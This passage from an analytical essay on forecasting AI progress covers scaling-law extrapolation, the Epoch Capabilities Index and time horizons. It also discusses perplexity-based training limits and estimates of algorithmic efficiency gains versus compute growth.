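A small percentage error in the loss corresponds to a larger one in compute, because most of the loss is a floor that more compute cannot reduce. By the Chinchilla formula, a transformer trained with 10^23 FLOP reaches a loss of about 2.00, of which 1.69 is the floor and only 0.31 depends on compute. At that loss, an error of 0.2% is equivalent to about 9% of the compute, an error of 1% to about 50%, and an error of 2.3% to a factor of 2.4. Delphi's forecast is excellent by this standard. Slightly worse forecasts would still be accurate enough to measure an efficiency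 gain of 10×, but not one of 1.5×.

The choice of formula alone can make extrapolations worse. *Skaling* (2026) compared several formulas by fitting each to the cheaper runs in an existing collection and predicting the 112 most expensive ones. The best general formula was off by 0.60% on average, and the Chinchilla formula by 3.9 times as much. The Chinchilla formula's error was largest, at 3.47%, for models with a nearly optimal balance between parameters and text, which developers aim for. At 10^23 FLOP, an error of that size would equal a factor of about 3.7 in compute. Gundlach's team assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct when they calculated the gain from switching rules, and their answer for 2023 was also 3.7×.

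Benchmark scores are harder to predict than the loss. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi models to forecast accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. The models below 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%, so their scores showed almost no trend. The researchers therefore showed each model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and varied the amount of help in steps. Accuracy rose smoothly with the help, and more help had much the same effect as more compute. This let them fit one curve to both help and compute, and use it to forecast accuracy without help.

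Using models of up to 10^20 FLOP, this method predicted the accuracy of the 10^23 FLOP model to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and one fitted to models of up to 10^22 FLOP was still 12 points too low. On a harder mathematics test, a standard curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted almost 100% for a larger model that scored 12%. Because results vary randomly between training runs, using one run at each compute budget instead of several raised the first method's average error from 3.3 points to 10.2.

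This helps developers who want to know what their next model will do, but the hints require problems with known and readable solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect such problems to become harder to find as models improve, unless the models can already solve nearly all of them. Problems for a benchmark of abilities beyond the frontier would be similarly hard to find.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether the relation between compute and scores stays the same as recipes change. They pooled thousands of publicly available models built with many recipes. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer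 models below the old boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, newer models' scores kept rising past it.

The boundary's stability is less surprising given that the later periods are only three months long. An efficiency gain of 3× a year amounts to about 1.3× in three months, which would barely move the boundary. Zhang and his co-authors also compared periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, to avoid extrapolating. Their check therefore tests whether the boundary is stable over a few months, but not whether it extends to larger amounts of compute. They also note that a new class of recipe could lift the boundary at any amount of compute.

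| Test | Recipes | Distance beyond the fitted runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin, Delphi | One | 300× in compute | Loss within 0.2% |
| *Predict before you train* | One | Up to 113× in compute | Loss within 0.66% |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, Delphi models | One | 1,000× in compute | Accuracy within 3 points with hints, 13 points too low without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Many, pooled | None in compute, one period in time | Within 2 points on four of six benchmarks |

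None of these tests checks a forecast of one recipe's gain over another. Such a forecast requires both recipes' curves to hold, and the old recipe's must hold further beyond its data. A test is feasible for LSTMs and transformers. The two measured points imply a gain of about 800× at 10^20 FLOP, so an LSTM should need about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10^20, a little less than Marin used for its largest model. Even an LSTM run of 10^20 FLOP would show whether its loss was still on the fitted curve. Nobody appears to have published either run.

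Extrapolation is more reliable when the two recipes are close. If last year's recipe needs 5 or 10 times as much compute to match this year's best model, the lab that owns it has to extend the curve only by that factor, and Delphi's forecast held at a factor of 300. The lab can also extend both curves past the frontier and estimate G(P) for these two recipes at levels that neither has reached. But this works only for recipes that exist. In 2016 researchers could have trained any number of LSTMs and fitted their scaling law perfectly without learning anything about the slope of the transformer's.

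## Capability indices that span model generations

Extrapolation works best for the loss, but forecasters want to know what models will be able to do. Benchmarks measure what models can do, but each one covers only a narrow range of capability. On a very hard benchmark, weak models all score near zero. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable. On an easy benchmark, strong models all score near the maximum. o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, so their scores would not show which is better. Most recent benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a year or two.

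A capability index is a single score, estimated from many benchmarks, that places models of different generations on one scale. If it works, analysts can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no benchmark was run on both.

### One scale from many benchmarks

The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and co-authors at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It resembles the statistics that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. The score of a model on a benchmark is

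score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point as capability increases. It is high if the tasks are all about equally hard, and low if they range from easy to very hard.

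The team used only models with results on at least four benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The fit did not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves.

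The scores don't determine the scale's unit or zero point. The formula would predict the same scores if every capability and difficulty doubled and every slope halved, or if every capability and difficulty rose by 10. The team fixed the unit and zero point by arbitrarily giving WinoGrande a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Epoch AI instead fixes its published index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Those two models scored 1.81 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 index points.

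The method can link two models that share no benchmark. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73% | Not tested | 1 |
| Middle model | 95% | 27% | 3 |
| Newer model | Not tested | 88% | 6 |

The curve reaches 73% one unit above a benchmark's difficulty, so the older model has a capability of 1. It reaches 95% at three units, so the middle model has a capability of 3. The middle model scored 27% on the hard benchmark, and the curve is at 27% one unit below the difficulty, so the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 4. The newer model's 88% on the hard benchmark puts it two units above that difficulty, at 6, which is five units ahead of the older model. The formula also predicts the two missing scores, about 5% for the older model on the hard benchmark and 99.8% for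 the newer model on the easy one.

The gap between the older and newer models depends heavily on the middle model's score on the easy benchmark. Had that score been 99% instead of 95%, the curve would have put the middle model 1.6 units higher, at 4.6, and the hard benchmark and the newer model would have moved up by the same amount. The gap would be 6.6 units instead of 5, because of four percentage points on a test that is easy for both the middle and newer models. In the real fit, most models share several benchmarks with others, so no single score has this much effect.

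### Time horizons and the pace of progress

Among models that set a record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). One year's rise is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65).

To give the numbers a meaning outside the scale, the team compared them with time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability, and the estimates came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The team fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. The R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was 0.85. The fitted relation is

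time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

in minutes. It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 23 minutes for GPT-4.5 and 3 hours for GPT-5. At 0.55 units a year, time horizons grow 7.6-fold a year and double about every four months.

Scores on a single benchmark usually predicted time horizons less well than the index did. The science exam GPQA Diamond reached an R² of 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath did better than the index, at 0.97, but on only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get with so few points. The index therefore seems to capture something that its component tests share. But the relation holds for tasks that take people minutes or hours, and the team also used it to predict a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028 (with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks). METR's side of the comparison has problems too. *AI R&D-relevant model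 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Looking for a sudden acceleration

A long series of scores might also reveal the start of a software intelligence explosion. To test this, the team simulated capabilities that suddenly began to rise faster, generated benchmark scores from them, and fitted the index to those scores. They then fitted a line with one bend to the best models' capabilities, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor. With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, provided that the acceleration applied to all models.

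The test also flagged accelerations in synthetic data with a constant pace. It did so 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Suppose that one period in ten contains a real acceleration and that the test never misses one. Out of 100 periods, it would flag the 10 real cases and about 34 of the other 90, so fewer than one in four flagged periods would contain a real acceleration. The team recommends the test only as a prompt for closer study.

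On the real data, the bend fell in April 2024. Progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just under the factor of 2 that the team required. Later analyses with more data also show acceleration. Epoch AI reports a 90% acceleration of its index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration of METR's time horizons that October. With data up to September 2026, it found that the frontier rose 6 points a year among ordinary models and 14 points a year among reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024. The agreement with METR's separate measurements is better evidence of acceleration than the test itself.

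### The latest readings

As of June 2026, Epoch AI computed the published index from 41 benchmarks. In mid-September, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had also reached 166, but it trailed Astra, which by then shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. In the 11 November issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a score of 169 for Astra and a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier.

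Astra's score had risen three points in two months. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new result anywhere can shift an old model's score. Three points is small on the whole scale, but the frontier advances 14 points a year, so it amounts to more than two months of progress.

Claude Fable 5.2 is about six points above the trend that Epoch AI had extrapolated from data up to June, or about five months ahead of it. The 90% prediction interval for that week was 164 to 174, so the model is at the upper edge. Bogaart and colleagues note that this is just one data point, and Epoch AI had also changed its method in the meantime.

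In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) switched the index to a Bayesian model because it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. For example, Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

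In the intervals that Epoch AI calculated before this change, uncertainty grew with distance from the models that define the scale. GPT-5 has no interval because its score is set at 150 by definition. GPT-5.1, which scored almost the same, had a 90% interval 2.3 points wide. The interval was 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scored 162, and 39 points wide for a weak model from 2023 that scored 54. A forecast for the models of 2028 lies much further from the defining models than Claude Fable 5 did, so it is more uncertain.

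### Above the frontier

The index includes benchmarks that are too hard for current models, and the fit assigns each of them a difficulty. These estimates do little to define capability levels beyond the frontier, because models score near zero on such benchmarks. Those scores lie at the flat bottom of the S-curve, where very different difficulties predict almost the same scores.

If the best model scores 2% on a new benchmark, the formula implies that the slope times the distance between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty is 3.9, but it doesn't determine the distance itself.

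| Slope of the benchmark | Distance from the best model to a score of 50% | Time to cover it at 0.55 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 units | 7 years |
| 2 | 1.9 units | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 1.0 unit | 1.8 years |

Analysts could estimate the slope from how fast scores rise as models improve, but scores near zero would have to be very precise. On a 50-problem test, a model that scores 2% has solved one problem, and one more lucky success would double its score. For this reason, the team expected that its fit had overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, and it gave those estimates wide error bars.

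Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was one of the most difficult benchmarks in the 2025 fit. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on it, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. These benchmarks went from too hard to place a model precisely to too easy. A score near the maximum sets only a minimum for a model's capability, just as an old recipe's largest failed run sets only a minimum for the compute that recipe needs.

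Perfect scores cause a further problem, because the S-curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability. One remedy is to "clip" such scores, or replace them with a value just below 100%. The choice of value can matter, because 99% and 99.9% are more than two units of capability apart on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that this choice affects the new version of the index.

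An index level that no model has reached therefore means very little. On any benchmark that today's best models have nearly solved, the formula predicts close to 100% for models at both 200 and 220. Only harder benchmarks could separate the two, and nobody can place those on the scale until some models score well above zero on them. People also interpret a gap in index points through the models at either end. A reader who has used both GPT-4 and GPT-5 has some feeling for the distance between them, and can place o1-mini about halfway. The team asks what tasks a system two such jumps beyond the current best could perform, and has no answer.

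The scale also depends on which tests are included. Mathematics and reasoning are probably over-represented, and if Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would give it twice the weight even though the models had not changed. Developers can also train for particular tests, which raises a model's place on the scale more than its general ability.

### Order and distance

A more basic objection is that capability scores are only ordinal, like finishing places in a race, which show who beat whom but not by how much. If so, we can say that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.5 more capable than GPT-4, but not that the two steps are about equal.

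Converting the index to time horizons shows why this objection is serious. On the paper's scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is 0.49 units and the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is 0.56. In time horizons, the first step adds 19 minutes and the second adds 158. Progress is therefore nearly steady in units but accelerates sharply in minutes. Both scales put the three models in the same order, and the S-curve formula predicts exactly the same benchmark scores when rewritten in minutes. Epoch AI calls its index linear, in the sense that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it adds that other things people care about need not be linear in index points.

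The reply is that the index predicts scores well, which would be hard to explain if its distances meant nothing. The formula uses one number per model and two per benchmark, and on average it explained 81% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% for those with more than 25. The spacing is also not entirely arbitrary, because one symmetrical curve shape fits benchmarks of very different difficulty on the index scale, whereas every benchmark needs a lopsided curve on a scale of minutes.

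The fit has systematic errors. Claude models did better than predicted on the software engineering tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Another analysis of nearly the same data found that a second number per model, called "Claudiness", explained much of the variation that the first did not. A model can therefore score higher than another on the index but do worse on the task a forecaster wants to predict.

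I find that the reply succeeds only where many benchmarks overlap.

Within that range, the data can show whether one curve fits every benchmark. Above the frontier there is nothing to fit.

Much of the work on efficiency needs only an index that ranks models in the right order. Measuring G(P) below the frontier, for example, requires knowing only which models reached P. The distances between scores matter when a forecaster converts index points at the frontier into a compute factor, because that requires knowing how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds.

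A sudden change of pace is also more trustworthy than a gradual one, because any smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a break by the same factor. If progress really jumped from 6 to 14 points a year in 2024, it more than doubled on every such scale, whereas a gradual speed-up over several years could disappear on a different scale.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

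In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare models by perplexity, which has a fixed unit and measures how well a model predicts unseen text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 0.90 in natural logarithms corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, as if the model were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens at each step. OpenAI published the loss, or "log-perplexity", of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same held-out data from its own codebase.

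Such a scale needs no refitting when a new model appears, and a loss of 0.70 is well defined before any model reaches it, but the loss value alone does not specify what such a model could do. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 and admits not knowing what they will be. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

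The two measures give different dates for when progress sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the old pace and 15 months at the new one. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. On Epoch AI's index, those models are 27 points apart and the acceleration came in 2024. The loss figures may also contain errors, because the held-out data set is small and OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the period.

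Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. It also said that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly that it does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Anthropic supported this with its own capability index, which, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, uses the Rosetta Stone method on a mix of internal and external benchmarks. The figures in the first two columns below come from *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* by the Chinese technology writer 极客慢生活 (2026).

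| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 | 147 |

GPT-4o and o3 have the same loss but differ by about 20 points in capability, which is well over a year of progress at the recent pace. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is about ten points less capable, so a loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but not o3. The Epoch AI and Anthropic indices agree to within about two points, which supports the reply to the ordinal objection, although Anthropic based its index on Epoch AI's and the two probably share benchmarks.

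*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's worries about such a limit. Laboratories would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Pachocki had already said that neglecting progress outside pre-training was a weakness. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the limit as one measure among several, but they think it plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training.

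They also show how a developer could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains one. Honest developers can also get figures that aren't comparable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, but one tokenizer splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. The losses per token are then 0.90 and 0.69, and the second model appears to have reached Pachocki's threshold. Measuring the loss per character on a shared data set would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put one together.

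Pachocki also acknowledged that nobody knows the floor of the loss, a weakness that is harder to fix. Suppose that the part of the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.1, close to the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers. If the floor is 0.50, reducing the loss from 0.90 to 0.70 halves that part and takes about 1,000 times the effective compute. If the floor is 0.65, the same reduction cuts that part to a fifth and takes about 10 million times the effective compute.

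## Separating compute from algorithms when both grow together

A capability index can show how much the best models have improved, but forecasters also need to know why. Between one frontier model and the next, developers usually use more compute and also change their algorithms, so the new score reflects both changes. Statisticians call this an identification problem because several explanations fit the data equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help distinguish between them.

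Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, while training compute for frontier language models grew about fivefold a year. If capability rises by k units each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) with the recipe held fixed, then a fivefold increase in compute accounts for 1.61k units of the year's progress, because ln 5 is about 1.61. Better recipes account for the remaining 0.55 − 1.61k units, so they improve efficiency by a factor of e^((0.55 − 1.61k)/k) a year.

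| Value of k | Units a year from compute | Units a year from recipes | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 49× |
| 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 8× |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 3× |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.3× |
| 0.34 | 0.55 | 0 | 1× |

Every row adds up to the same 0.55 units, so analysts cannot use the frontier scores to tell which row is correct. They have to estimate k from other data, ideally from models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute.

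### A scaling law with a time trend

Ho and colleagues tackled the problem in 2024 by collecting many models of different sizes from the same years. Their dataset had more than 400 language models tested on standard texts such as WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia. For 231 of these, they knew the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. They used at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 of the 231.

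They started from the formula that splits the loss into a parameter term and a data term, and replaced the actual parameters N and tokens D with "effective" ones that grow with the date:

N_eff = N × e^(p × t) and D_eff = D × e^(q × t)

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and p and q are rates that the fit estimates. A model from a later year then behaves like an older model with more parameters and more training text. The fit estimates the effect of size from models of different sizes from the same year, and attributes whatever size cannot explain to the date. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two rates add. For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, compute efficiency would double every 8.

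Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of this model by leaving out one data point at a time and predicting it from the rest. Their preferred variant explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Its estimate was that the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is equivalent to efficiency gains of 1.8× to 6.3× a year. Pooling the ten best variants gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

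Comparing the variants left more unsettled than the central estimate suggests. Some variants allowed the scaling exponents to differ or to change over time, so that better recipes could steepen the curve instead of only shifting it. These predicted the held-out results almost as well, although steepening and shifting the curve imply very different gains at large scale. When the team removed the transformers from the data, the estimate was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, and the negative values mean that recipes got worse. Anson Ho later wrote for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure could move most of the gain from data efficiency to parameter efficiency, though the total stayed fairly stable.

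Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain, though no pair of models in the data showed a gain near that size. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold, and physical compute accounts for just under two-thirds of that on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement in loss between scaling and algorithms using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. Scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the gains, and for 81% of the gain from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3. They cautioned that any such division is hard because developers had historically introduced better algorithms and larger models at the same time.

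### Whitfill's objection

Using a time trend requires the stronger assumption that all models from the same date have equally good recipes, whoever made them. Parker Whitfill of MIT argued that this assumption could make the estimated rate much too low or much too high.

Suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points of capability, and that each year every laboratory uses 5 times as much compute and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient. Capability then rises 11.8 points a year, 7.0 from compute and 4.8 from algorithms. An analyst who doesn't know these figures estimates the value of compute by comparing a large laboratory with a small one that uses a tenth of the compute.

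| The large laboratory's recipe | Apparent value of ten times the compute | Estimated yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as efficient as the small one's | 14.8 points | 1.25× |
| Equally efficient | 10 points | 3× |
| A third as efficient | 5.2 points | 35× |

In the first row, the large laboratory has a better recipe and the analyst attributes the resulting gain to compute, which leaves little for recipes to explain over time. In the last row, its recipe is worse and the analyst attributes the shortfall to compute. Both situations are plausible, because the best-funded developers can hire the best researchers, but some may use compute to make up for poor recipes, as people commonly suppose Meta and xAI do.

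According to Ho, Whitfill found that the true growth rate might be as little as one-ninth of the 2024 estimate. If that refers to the exponential rate, compute requirements would halve about every six years instead of every eight months, and efficiency would improve by only about 1.1× a year. Ho called the rebuttal potentially devastating. Whitfill also found a bug in the code, but fixing it changed little.

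Ho's 2026 summary keeps the central estimate of 3× a year and gives it a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×, based on updated data. The lower end is close to that of the original interval, but the upper end is ten times higher. The interval assumes the model is right, so a mistaken assumption about laboratories would add to the uncertainty.

### The index and the Llama models

For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and a different group of co-authors looked for models that developers had deliberately built with much the same algorithms and data. Meta's Llama models come in families of this kind, whose members differ mainly in size. Any difference in capability within a family should therefore be due to compute.

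They described every model by

C = k log F + b

where C is its score on their capability scale, F its training compute and b the quality of its recipe. The logarithm is the natural one. On a graph of capability against log compute, k is the slope of a line and b its height.

The team first fitted a line to C against log F within each of three Llama families. The average slope was k = 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, or roughly 9 points on Epoch AI's published index. They then used this average slope to calculate b = C − k log F for every other model. Finally, they measured how fast b had risen among frontier models, excluding distilled ones, and found Δb = 0.297 a year.

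The old recipe needs enough extra compute to add 0.297 units, so

yearly gain = exp(Δb / k) = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Recipes became about 6 times as efficient each year. With compute held fixed, better recipes would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, just over half of the total yearly gain.

GPT-5 scored 2.65, and Grok 4, released about a month earlier with about five times the compute, scored 2.51. The difference in b is 0.14 + 0.168 × log 5, or 0.41 units, which makes GPT-5's recipe about 11 times as efficient as Grok 4's. That is more than a year of average progress, between two laboratories' models released about a month apart. The gap supports Whitfill's complaint about assuming equal recipes. The index method lets b differ between laboratories, unlike the 2024 model, but it still assumes that Meta's k applies to all of them.

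The answer depends heavily on which Llama family supplies k:

| Family | k | Δb a year | Yearly gain, most capable models | Yearly gain, best recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) | 8× (6× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) | 4× (3× to 6×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) | 30× (20× to 40×) |

(The values of k and Δb are rounded, so they reproduce the gains only roughly. The ranges are 95% intervals.)

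The slope k affects the gain in two ways. A lower k attributes less of the progress to compute, which leaves a larger Δb for recipes. It also means the old recipe needs more compute to gain each unit, so each unit of Δb is equivalent to more compute. The second effect alone would raise the gain from about 4× to about 9× when k changes from 0.20 to 0.12. The increase in Δb from 0.26 to 0.40 accounts for the rest of the rise to 20×.

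The team was suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. As far as they knew, Meta had not distilled the smaller models from the larger ones. Distillation would have made the small models look too good for their compute, and the estimate of k would have been too low. The slope is also quite noisy because each family has only four models.

The team also estimated k from the Llama families, none of which were reasoning models, but applied it to models that were. All the models that set capability records after September 2024 were reasoning models. If reasoning training changes how steeply capability rises with compute, the Llama slope gives the wrong b for these models. The method also treats k as constant over time, which assumes that a recipe's efficiency gain is the same at every scale. The team said they had too little data to test this, and suggested that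 compute requirements might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. The small-scale experiments with LSTMs and transformers also suggest that efficiency gains are larger at larger scales.

### The most capable models and the best recipes

The last column of the table tracks the model with the best recipe at each date, which has the highest b. It may be smaller than the most capable model, which has the highest C, and may never have set a capability record. Averaged over the three families, b rose faster among the best-recipe models, gaining about 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

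Suppose the best model of one year scores 1.8 with 10^25 FLOP. A year later, lab X trains a model with 10^26 FLOP that sets a new record of 2.3, and lab Y trains one with 10^25 FLOP that scores 2.2. At k = 0.168, the extra compute explains 0.39 of X's 0.5-unit improvement, so its recipe is better by only 0.11 units, an efficiency gain of about 2×. Y used no extra compute, so its recipe is better by the full 0.4 units, a gain of about 11×. A series of record-setting models would therefore include X's 2× gain instead of the 11× gain that a series of best recipes would include.

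The 9× is the more relevant figure if Y's recipe would work equally well at X's scale, because some laboratory could then soon combine the two. It is also more sensitive to errors in estimated compute. Since b is calculated by subtracting k log F, underestimating F by a factor of three raises b by 0.18 units, more than half the average yearly progress. Picking the highest b at each date favours models with such errors, just as the threshold method favours models whose estimated compute is too low. The 6× is less affected because a capability record doesn't depend on the compute estimate.

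In his summary for Epoch AI, Ho also lists an ordinary regression on the same project's data that gave 20× a year, with an interval from 7× to 40×. The index removed one of the main obstacles by providing a long series of comparable scores. The remaining range, from 4× to 20× or more, comes mostly from not knowing how much a tenfold increase in compute would have raised scores if the algorithms had stayed the same.

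### Splitting the growth of time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced the index with METR's time horizons. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute. The growth rate of time horizons is then

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of compute + growth of efficiency)

with all growth rates in logarithms. The elasticity γ does the same job as k. It is the percentage by which time horizons rise when effective compute rises by 1%.

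γ was estimated from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the recipe changed little within each family. The Qwen time horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, while the Llama ones came from running METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope fitted all 30 data points well (R² = 0.91) when each combination of family and benchmark had its own intercept, although the points levelled off at the top.

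A possible explanation for the levelling off is that Meta trained Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so the balance between parameters and data changed with size. Replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, according to the Chinchilla formula, raised the R² to 0.95.

This correction does not explain why LLaMA 3.1 gave such a low k on the index. The largest model used 51 times as much compute as the smallest. If both trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla formula implies that a developer who kept model size and training data in balance would have needed an 88-fold increase in compute for the same improvement in loss. Using 88 instead of 51 spreads the same rise in capability over a larger increase in compute, which lowers k further.

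Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes time horizons about 2.8 times longer. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, which requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. After subtracting the growth in physical compute among models with known figures, they estimated that efficiency improved 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×. They noted that this estimate, unlike the 2024 one, includes post-training and measures something with some economic meaning. They also warned against trusting it far beyond the two model families used to estimate γ.

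The 3.5×, which appears to confirm the 3× from 2024, is much lower than the 20× that LLaMA 3.1 gives on the index because the two estimates use different rates of capability growth. *Rosetta Stone* puts them on one scale by finding that each unit of capability on the index multiplies time horizons by e^3.69. An elasticity of 0.454 therefore corresponds to k = 0.123, almost the same as LLaMA 3.1's 0.12, so the estimated effect of compute is nearly the same in both. But growth of 0.55 units a year on the index means that time horizons double about every four months, not seven. Putting four months into the time-horizon formula, with the same growth in compute, gives about 25× a year instead of 3.5×.

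Published rates differ partly because they cover different periods. Time horizons and the index both sped up in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Unless compute also grew faster, a method that fixes the value of compute in advance attributes the whole speed-up to algorithms. The two teams' agreement on the slope is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates draw on Llama 3.1.

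### Efficiency that depends on compute

All these methods treat the growth of compute and the improvement of recipes as separate causes that happen to coincide. Whitfill and colleagues proposed that one produces the other. Researchers find better recipes by running experiments, experiments need compute, and laboratories have been increasing that compute too. Their equation, taken from the economics of growth, is

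dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

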